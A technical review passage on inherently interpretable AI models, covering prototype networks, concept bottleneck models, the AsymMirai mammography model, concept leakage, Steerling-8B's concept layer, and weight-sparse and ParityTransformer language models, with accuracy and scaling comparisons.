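The transparent models described so far start from inputs that people understand, such as age or late payments. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels instead gives a model 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. None of these numbers has a fixed meaning, because the same pixel may show a wing in one picture and sky in another.

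A logistic regression could still give each number a weight, but a birdwatcher would learn nothing from a weight of 0.03 on the green value in row 80, column 112, from a tree split on whether that value exceeds 130, or from a GAM's curve for it. Such models fail Lipton's test of decomposability. They also predict badly, because a bird that moves slightly to the left covers different pixels, while each weight still applies to the same pixel as before. Adding terms for pairs of values would help little, since there are about 11 billion pairs to choose from and even an eye covers many pixels.

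Researchers have therefore kept neural networks for perception and made only the final step readable. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the answer from them. A person can follow the last step of either model but not the network before it, so the explanation's value depends on that network's output.

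### How ProtoPNet compares patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the image, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells, or patches, holds a list of between 128 and 512 numbers.
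2. The model compares every patch with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, the model takes the squared distance d² to the closest patch and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect.
4. For each species, the model multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

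In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. In another example, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for its head and 4.392 for its wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's total, and a birdwatcher could compare the patches in each pair.

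Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes while the final weights stay fixed, at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. It penalizes classification errors, as well as photographs with no patch close to a prototype of the right species or with a patch close to a prototype of a wrong one. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Without this stage, a prototype would be a list of numbers that might match no real picture. The third stage refits the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a gull".

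### How a concept bottleneck model reaches its answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) write the design as x → c → y. A network g predicts the concepts c from the image x, and a second model f predicts the answer y from those concepts alone. They tested it on the same bird species, using 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour. They also tested it on 36,369 knee X-rays, where it predicted a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space.

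Joint training minimizes the sum of two losses:

L_Y( f(g(x)), y ) + λ Σ L_C( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

The first is the task loss, which penalizes wrong answers. The second is the concept loss, which penalizes wrong values for each concept j and is weighted by λ. At λ = 0 the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning. The developer can also train the two parts independently, with f learning from the true concepts, or sequentially, with f learning from the predictions of the trained g.

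The bottleneck lets a person correct the model while using it. Suppose f is 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs, and g scores a knee 2 on both. The predicted grade is 2.4. If a radiologist sees that the apparent spurs are a flaw in the image, they can set that score to 0, and the grade falls to 1.4.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' values. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, and the test assumed that the person correcting them never made a mistake. When the team lowered λ to 0.01 on the X-rays, the middle layer no longer matched its labels well, so putting in the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

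The final step, f, is not always readable either. It is a linear model for birds but a small neural network for X-rays, so a radiologist can change the ten concepts and see how the predicted grade changes, but can't read off each concept's weight. On X-rays, a linear f was about as accurate without corrections, but corrections improved it less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

### Accuracy on birds and knee X-rays

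Each row below compares a model with an unconstrained network from the same paper. The bird figures are the share of photographs classified correctly, and the knee figures are the RMSE of the predicted grade, so lower is better for knees.

| Task and model | With readable step | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ProtoPNet on VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
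| Birds, concept bottleneck, joint training | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Birds, concept bottleneck, independent training | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Knees, concept bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 0.441 |

The two ProtoPNet rows show the lowest and highest accuracies among six base networks. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but required 30 prototypes per species. These figures are for photographs cropped to the bird. On full photographs, a combination of three reached 80.8%, while the best network that Chen and colleagues list reached 86.5%.

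On the X-rays, the bottleneck was more accurate than the unconstrained network, and a sequential version matched that network with about a quarter of the data. However, the bottleneck had also learned from ten extra labels per image. An unconstrained network that learned to predict the same labels as a side task had an RMSE of 0.425, close to the bottleneck's, so much of the benefit on X-rays may come from the labels. On birds, such a network reached 83.8% accuracy, 3.7 points better than the joint bottleneck.

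Concepts did help when the background changed. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each species onto one type of scenery for training and another for testing. The unconstrained network was right 37% of the time and the joint bottleneck 52%. The bottleneck probably did better because many species share a concept, so the model sees each concept against many backgrounds.

Since then, many developers have stopped collecting concept labels. Instead, they use a vision-language model, a network trained to match pictures with text, to score how well an image fits each concept's name. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) report 83.2% on the bird data with such a model. That is slightly better than the unconstrained network of 2020, but the new model uses a much stronger image network. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes that models built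 without concept labels still tend to score below opaque networks in tests run by the models' own developers.

### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mammography is a more important test than identifying birds. Mirai, an opaque model, predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from four X-rays, two views of each breast. A convolutional network extracts features from each image, and a transformer combines them.

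Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found a clue to how it works. They replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, and Mirai then predicted a low risk every time, even when the images showed a lesion that needed attention. Mirai evidently depends on differences between the two sides. The team kept its convolutional network and replaced the transformer with a direct comparison. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, set out the calculation:

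1. At each location, subtract the left breast's features from the right's and ignore the signs.
2. Keep the largest difference in each feature within a small window, which allows for slight misalignment.
3. Use learned weights to turn the differences in each window into one asymmetry score.
4. Take the highest-scoring window in each of the two views, and average the two scores to get the risk score.

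Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on screening examinations from 16,314 patients, though only 5,419 had enough follow-up for the five-year test.

| Years ahead | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Mirai and AsymMirai scored the same patients, and a test that accounts for this found a significant difference in performance at every horizon. Donnelly and colleagues describe the performance as similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap. AsymMirai's loss of 0.05 in AUC is almost as large as Mirai's advantage over Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard risk model based on family and personal history. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes that comparison, which used different patients and found a five-year AUC of 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick.

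Both models did worse for African American patients than for white patients. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, while Mirai's was 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data for the convolutional network that the models share, less than 4% of which came from African Americans. Mirai's accuracy also varies from place to place. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an AUC of 0.63 among 3,110 Mexican women.

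AsymMirai has a lower AUC than Mirai, but it shows radiologists which window produced the score. The display shows values the model uses, whereas a post-hoc heat map only estimates what mattered. In one patient with implants, a view of the right breast left out the implant, and AsymMirai scored her as moderate risk because of the mismatch. A radiologist could see this and discount the score. Mirai correctly ranked this patient as low risk, but it gave high scores to two other women who did not develop cancer and whose images also caused errors in AsymMirai. Mirai's output did not show what had gone wrong.

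AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 in 183 patients for whom the window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. The group is small, and the researchers identified the useful cut-off from the same data. Most of these patients' breasts had changed little, and only 0.9% of the wider group with a stable window developed cancer, compared with 2.6% of all patients. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), which follows asymmetry over several screenings, treats a stable location as a sign of persistent abnormality and gives its risk score more weight. The two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a doctor should not take a stable window alone as a sign of either low or high risk.

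Asymmetry seems to be a marker of risk. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) estimates the age of each breast from its image, and found larger left-right differences in estimated age before cancer in two data sets, including the one AsymMirai's patients came from. But Mirai also uses other information. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with AsymMirai's, so a straight-line fit to AsymMirai's scores would account for only about half of the variation in Mirai's.

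### Matches that a person would not accept

AsymMirai shows where two breasts differ but not how the tissue differs. Prototype networks have the same weakness. *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is linear, its predictions depend only on prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third depends on what the convolutional network has learned and isn't guaranteed.

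When the model matches a bird's wing to a prototype wing, a birdwatcher may assume that the stripes made them similar, even if the network responded to the colour of the light. The numbers for a patch can also depend on pixels well outside it, because each convolutional layer mixes in information from neighbouring cells. Some prototypes do not show birds. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose closest training patches came from several species usually showed background, and they could remove these automatically. A background typical of one species, such as open sea behind an albatross, could pass that check.

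*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by adding a further explanation to each prototype after training. Ghosh and colleagues do something similar for AsymMirai, linking the features behind a risk score to sentences in the radiologist's report. Both additions help the reader, but they may be unfaithful to the network, which is the problem the design was meant to avoid.

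### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models avoid some of this ambiguity by naming what they detect, but a concept's score may contain information that its name does not suggest, which is called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that must tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contain no 4s or 5s, so both concepts are always false and should be useless, yet their scores help to predict the answer. A 9 might score 0.10 for "is a 4" because the two digits look alike, while a 0 might score only 0.01, and the model's final step can learn to use the difference.

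*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, c is the yes/no version of the concepts and ĉ is their scores. If odd and even digits are equally common, the yes/no concepts leave one bit of uncertainty. If the scores reveal the answer completely, they leave none, and the leakage is one bit.

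Rounding every score to yes or no would stop the leak in this example, but leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take, according to *Promises and Pitfalls*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that even when a model predicts its concepts well, it can still pass on information unrelated to their meaning.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two tests for leakage, in which concept scores carry information other than the concepts themselves. The first test gives each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, so the labels reveal nothing about the picture or the answer. A model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way. The second test replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values. If accuracy falls, the final step was relying on something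 else in the scores. A widely used design without concept labels leaked strongly. The paper's own model, which also learns how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is useful. Concept lists are rarely complete, and a model that has to recognize reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets that information some other way. In tests on the bird data, removing concepts most hurt the models that allowed the least leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training a model to be accurate both when it uses its own concept scores and when someone replaces them all with the true values. Corrections would then still improve the predictions despite the leakage.

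This addresses the concern about corrections better than the concern about interpreting the model. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete, whether or not the model leaks information. But if the final step is linear and uses only yes/no concepts, a reader can trace exactly how the model got from those concepts to each prediction, including the wrong ones. Such a model is less accurate.

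### Adding an unnamed channel

A hybrid bottleneck allows for an incomplete list of concepts by predicting y from f(c, z), where z is a set of extra, unnamed features that the network learns from the image. If z is large enough, the hybrid can represent anything that an unconstrained network can, so in principle it can recover all the accuracy that the bottleneck lost. In the results of Koh and colleagues, that loss was 2.4 percentage points on birds with joint training and 6.5 with independent training, and there was no loss on the knee X-rays. These figures are estimates of the possible gain, and a hybrid trained on real data could do better or worse.

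The unnamed features leave part of the prediction unexplained. If the named concepts add 1 to a crow's score and the unnamed features add 3, the concepts account for only a quarter of the total. Corrections also become less reliable. If someone changes "black wings" to "no", the unnamed features may still contain the colour of the wings, so the prediction may hardly change. Panousis and Marcos call the result a partial black box.

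Developers can limit this problem by penalizing use of the channel or by training it to contain no information about the named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods, the second in a language model with a concept layer. Even if both methods work perfectly, the unnamed channel still has no explanation.

Naming the extra features afterwards is also difficult. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, extracted 65,536 features from an image network using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even so, 27% to 45% of the concepts on two lists related to ImageNet had no matching feature. The team therefore removed the least useful features and added a layer of named concepts.

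### The Clarity study

Panousis and Marcos measured how far concept models give up correct concepts in exchange for accuracy. They score each model on three quantities. Accuracy (A) is the share of images that it classifies correctly. Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts that it leaves unused for a given image, since nobody wants to read hundreds. Precision (P) is the share of the concepts in use that human annotators had marked as present. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

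Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of the three is low, so a model can't make up for false concepts with high accuracy. On the bird data, with 312 possible concepts, the results included these:

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts in use per image | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 83.2% | about 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| Highest Clarity | 77.5% | about 11 | 54% | 0.72 |
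| Standard concept bottleneck | 61.7% | about 20 | 65% | 0.63 |

The most accurate model uses a vision-language model's scores and was trained without concept labels. It shows about 51 concepts for a typical bird, and about 43 of them are wrong. The two birds that Panousis and Marcos use as illustrations have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing attributes at random would give a precision of about 9%. The model's explanations are only slightly more precise, yet it identifies the right species five times out of six. The scores clearly contain much information about the species, even though most of the concept names attached to them are wrong.

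The model with the highest Clarity, which learned from human concept labels, gives up 5.7 points of accuracy, and more than half of its concepts are correct. The loss was larger on a set of 700 types of scene, where accuracy fell from 65.1% to 56.4% while precision rose from 10% to only 35%. However, a better method of selecting concepts can gain a lot of accuracy with little loss of precision. The standard bottleneck has slightly better precision than the model with the highest Clarity, but its accuracy is almost 16 points lower.

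Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the concepts that models had used for 30 images and asked whether each model had classified the image correctly. Average trust in a model rose with its Clarity, with a correlation of 0.97. Trust had a correlation of 0.94 with precision alone and −0.47 with accuracy, the latter not significant. The reported p-values imply that only eight models were compared, too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. Average trust also doesn't show whether people could tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes.

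## Language models trained to be interpretable

The image models above choose from a fixed list of answers, such as 200 bird species, while a language model has to continue any text. It usually does this by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and it may have 100,000 tokens to choose from.

### Why trees, point scores and GAMs can't model language

A GAM that predicts the next token from the previous 1,000 would need a value, at each position, for every pairing of a token there with a candidate next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that makes 10¹³ values, over a thousand times the number of parameters in the largest model in this section.

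A sum would also give wrong answers. "Very good" and "not bad" are praise, while "very bad" and "not good" are criticism. This is the XOR problem, which no point score or GAM without pair terms can solve. Pair terms don't help with parity, which also occurs in language. For example, a straight quotation mark opens a quotation if an even number of marks came before it and closes one if the number was odd.

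A decision tree can represent a pattern such as greeting a user by a name mentioned earlier, but each leaf makes one fixed prediction, so the tree needs at least one leaf for every name. It may also need a separate set of leaves for every position where the name could appear. With 10,000 names and 1,000 positions, that could mean ten million leaves for this one pattern. A transformer handles the same pattern with attention, an operation that finds a relevant earlier token and copies information from it, whatever the name is.

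A large enough decision tree could in principle store the right prediction for every possible text up to some length, but nobody could read it. Developers have therefore kept the transformer and tried to build readable structure into it during training. The resulting models are still opaque as a whole, so they count as augmented in this report, though some of their developers call them inherently interpretable.

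### How Guide Labs labelled its training text

The largest language model trained to be interpretable is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes how it works. It is a diffusion language model, which means it learns to restore tokens hidden at random during training. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

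Like a concept bottleneck for images, Steerling needs training data labelled with concepts. No suitable list of concepts existed, so the team built one in three stages:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them a few sentences long. A language model gave each passage 10 to 15 short tags. For example, a passage about a Pokémon game received "gaming", "random-generation" and, for its tone, "neutral". This produced about 14 million different tags.
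2. A program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and the team discarded incoherent groups. A language model named each remaining group and merged near-duplicates, which left over 33,000 concepts.
3. The team trained a smaller network to assign concepts to any passage and ran it on the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

The labels are noisy. Another language model rated how relevant the third stage's labels were to new passages, and its ratings averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present.

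Each label applies to a whole passage and doesn't show which words express the concept. Steerling gives every concept a probability at every token, and training compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. If the probabilities for "football" at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the passage is labelled "football", training pushes this probability towards 1.

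### The additive concept layer

A transformer turns the text into a list of numbers for each position, called the hidden state, h. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a final matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The named part, k, is a sum over the labelled concepts. Each concept has its own learned direction, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The unnamed part, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The leftover part, ε, is whatever the other two miss. Since the final step only multiplies and adds, the score of a token y splits in the same way, where W_y is the row of W for that token:

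score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

In an invented example, the token "goal" has a score of 3.0. The concept "football" would add 2.0 at full activation, but its activation is 0.9, so it contributes 1.8. The rest comes from "injuries" (−0.2), the unnamed concepts (1.1) and the leftover (0.3). In the later stages of training, Madsen and colleagues kept only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed concepts at each position, so a reader has at most 160 concepts to examine for each token.

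Training adds three penalties to the usual penalty for predicting wrong tokens. The first penalizes activations of named concepts that don't match the labels. The second trains the unnamed concepts to fill in what the correct named concepts would miss. The third penalizes correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Training also randomly drops some of the leftover so the model can't rely on it too heavily. For much of training, the true labels sometimes replace the predicted concepts, which discourages leakage.

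The leftover is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three parts always add up to exactly h. Removing the layer from the finished model would therefore leave its unedited predictions unchanged. The split would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless, so the value of the explanation depends on how small the leftover is and whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

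Steerling also uses a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each prompt token mattered to the output. The method starts from the numbers that represent a hidden token and moves in small steps to those that represent the actual token. It measures how strongly the output score responds at each step and adds up the results. Most language models are not trained on text with blanks in place of words, so their response to a blank may mean little. Steerling's training included hidden tokens throughout, but not the blends of hidden and real tokens that the intermediate steps use, so the method still depends partly on unfamiliar inputs.

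To find related training data, the software converts a passage of output into a list of numbers and searches the labelled corpus for the passages with the most similar lists. In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the top ten results included the passage itself 96.8% of the time.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes its search of the training data as tracing tokens to the data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues say, more carefully, that the search measures similarity, not influence. If 500 web pages repeat the same false claim about a medicine, the search may return ten of them, but removing those ten from the training data might not change the model's answer.

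### Whether the cost grows with scale

To measure how much the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without it. They used four compute budgets for each of the four families, covering about three orders of magnitude, and tried several model sizes at each budget. They then estimated the lowest loss each family could reach with compute C and fitted a curve of the form

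L(C) = a × C^α

The loss L is lower when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. A more negative α means L falls faster as compute grows.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Change in the ratio of losses per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | −2.3% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | −4.3% |

Madsen and colleagues call the difference a small, fixed offset in the exponents and conclude that the cost of interpretability doesn't grow with scale. However, a fixed offset in an exponent is not a fixed cost. Dividing one left-to-right curve by the other gives

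L(with) / L(without) = constant × C^(−0.010)

so the ratio changes with every increase in compute. Suppose the concept model's loss is 5% higher at some budget. With ten times the compute it would be 2.6% higher, with a hundred times 0.3% higher, and with a thousand times 2% lower. Had the offset been +0.010, the gap would have widened at a similar rate. The fits support the conclusion because of the direction of the offset, and its being fixed is no help.

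The curves imply that concept models eventually overtake ordinary ones, probably because they exaggerate how much concept models improve with scale. Madsen and colleagues explain that all their concept models used the same long list of concepts, which took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models. Those models therefore performed unusually badly for the compute spent on them, which made the curves too steep. Steerling's results confirm this. The simple curve predicted a loss of 2.25 at Steerling's compute, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that levels off at a minimum loss came closer, predicting 2.61.

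The second kind of curve also suggests a small penalty for Steerling. It puts the minimum loss of diffusion models without concepts at 2.66, which is 0.06 below Steerling's loss. But the 90% confidence interval for that minimum runs from 1.95 to 2.84, so the penalty could be much larger. A direct test would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, but the scaling experiments used smaller models.

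The results are evidence against a penalty that grows quickly over the range tested, but they don't establish the "fixed tax" that Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo inferred in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025) from earlier experiments, in which the two curves were nearly parallel. Even a constant gap in loss can take much more compute to close. With α = −0.060, making up for a 5% higher loss takes 1.05^(1/0.06), or about 2.3, times the compute.

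The layer's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows. It is 4% at 8 billion parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect less than 1% in the largest models. If the number of concepts stays fixed, the layer grows in proportion to the transformer's width, while the transformer grows with its depth times the square of its width. But the team hopes to use millions of concepts eventually, and a layer of the present design with 30 times as many concepts would be about as large as the rest of Steerling.

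### Steerling's scores against its peers

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows four of them. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and Math has harder problems.

| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
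| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 16.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 19.1 |

Steerling scores 6.2 points, or about 11%, below the six peers' average of 57.8, close to the 10% gap that the team reports. It beats two of them, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek 7B, but trails OLMo 2 by almost 16 points. The gap is larger among versions trained to follow instructions, where Steerling averages 33.6 on six tests, 26% below the average of 45.4 for five peers.

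These scores can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. The peers had more compute and different data, and all but LLaDA generate text from left to right. Steerling's training also had problems unrelated to concepts. Midway through, the training program began hiding so much of the text that the MMLU score later fell by about a quarter from its peak. Repairing the damage took another 150 billion tokens of training.

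### How much of a prediction the named concepts explain

When Guide Labs released Steerling, it reported that over 84% of the contribution to each token came from the concept layer. Later versions reached 88% and, after instruction training, 89%. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they give only an upper limit on the named concepts' contribution.

The calculation also does not account for whether each part raises or lowers the score. It adds the absolute values of the named and unnamed parts, then divides by the sum of the absolute values of the named, unnamed and leftover parts. If the named part adds 6 to a score, the unnamed part subtracts 5 and the leftover adds 1, the concept share is 11/12, or 92%, even though the leftover equals half of the final score of 2.

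The evidence on whether the leftover matters is mixed. Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmark scores. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without it, the model lost so much ability that they decided to keep the leftover.

Some choices can't come from a single named concept. If the direction for "addition" raises the score of "7" more than that of "8", a higher activation widens the difference but can't reverse it, so the concept favours "7" for both 3 + 4 and 3 + 5. Something else must supply the right digit, perhaps the unnamed concepts, the leftover, or a pattern across many named activations. The last of these would be leakage.

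Steerling's concept loss, which measures how well its named activations match the labels, is 0.002. This is little evidence of a good match, because a passage has only about eight labels out of more than 33,000, and a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs' AUC of 0.962 for detecting concepts in new text is better evidence. Instruction training, however, increased the measured overlap between the named and unnamed parts from 1.55 to 2.86.

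In a forum thread about *Steerling-8B*, one commenter suspected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Subtracting a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount, which partly addresses this concern. However, the transformer computes h before the layer splits it, so earlier computation may already have determined the answer for other reasons, which the named concepts describe only loosely.

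Steering experiments, which add a concept's direction to the hidden state to make the model write about that concept, don't settle whether the transformer's layers normally use the direction either. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the team added them. Special training improved the results, and steered text then scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality, on scales from 0 to 2. The combined score of 1.15 was no better than the 1.16 that the earlier version achieved when the team named the concept in the prompt. Steering also changes the transformer's layers below the concept layer, so the experiments show only that those layers can respond to a concept's direction.

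Those layers contain 96% of the parameters and remain opaque. If Steerling recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the concept layer might show that "cardiology" and "drug interactions" contributed to the answer, but it wouldn't show whether the transformer processed the patient's weight incorrectly or retrieved a false fact. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

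### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make transformers more interpretable by training them with most weights set to zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each unit interacts directly with only a few others. In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, and a single unit often takes part in many unrelated computations.

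Training starts with a dense network. After each step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually lowers the number it keeps, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The researchers trained the models on Python code. To find the part of a model responsible for a simple task, called a circuit, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. Across 20 tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

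One circuit decides whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only nine connections and works as follows:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
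3. A positive value leads the model to write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

A person can work through these steps by hand, so the circuit meets Lipton's strictest standard, simulatability, for this one task. The model also relies on its circuits, since removing the few units in them badly damaged performance on the tasks, even with the rest of the network intact.

Another circuit decides whether a list in the code is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 gives 0.1. But a nested list with 2 in 40 gives only 0.05, which is lower than the flat list's average. Gao's team predicted from this circuit that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the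 same mistake.

The three circuits that the researchers fully analysed are best cases, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Some of their units also have other functions elsewhere in the code, and the circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones had an explanation that passed its tests, far more than in dense models.

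The main drawback is the amount of compute these models need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, full blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model's weights break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for full blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. The team also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

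### The ParityTransformer

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, an attempt at a compromise that requires less compute. It keeps the weights dense but limits what passes between some of its layers. Before each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, the model has to rewrite its hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

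Storing learned directions for every feature in every layer would take too much memory, and loading them would take too much time. The ParityTransformer instead computes each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. For each coordinate, it counts the ones in a fixed selection of the digits, and the coordinate is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and last digits is positive because both are ones, while a coordinate that uses the first two digits is negative because only one of them is. The selections ensure that any two features have nearly perpendicular directions, so the features interfere little with each other.

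To avoid scoring every feature, the model also arranges them in levels. It scores all the features at the top level, then only those linked to the highest-scoring ones.

The ParityTransformer's features are unlabeled, so a person still has to work out what each one means, as with the features that sparse autoencoders find in an already trained model. But a feature found by a sparse autoencoder may play no part in the original model's computation, whereas the ParityTransformer's feed-forward layers receive only the selected features. Its attention layers are not restricted in this way. Mack and colleagues found that their features were at least as good as those of a sparse autoencoder for detecting concepts, and better for steering and precise edits.

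The largest ParityTransformer has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. A dense model reached nearly the same loss after 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability. The ParityTransformer matched or beat the dense model on standard tests, but they had stopped training the dense model early so that the losses would match. The result is therefore weak evidence of how good a ParityTransformer could become.

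### The distance to the leading models

| Model | Size | What a person can read | Cost compared with an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | The features entering each feed-forward layer | 8 to 14 times the training compute |
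| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | The final split into concepts | 4% of parameters; effect on ability at this size unknown |

The designs that make more of the computation interpretable require more compute and have stayed smaller. The models' abilities also differ widely. The weight-sparse models' tasks were to choose between two continuations of a line of Python. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a short description from four options, the largest ParityTransformer scored 38.5% and Steerling scored 70.3%, while guessing gives 25%. Steerling solved only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions.

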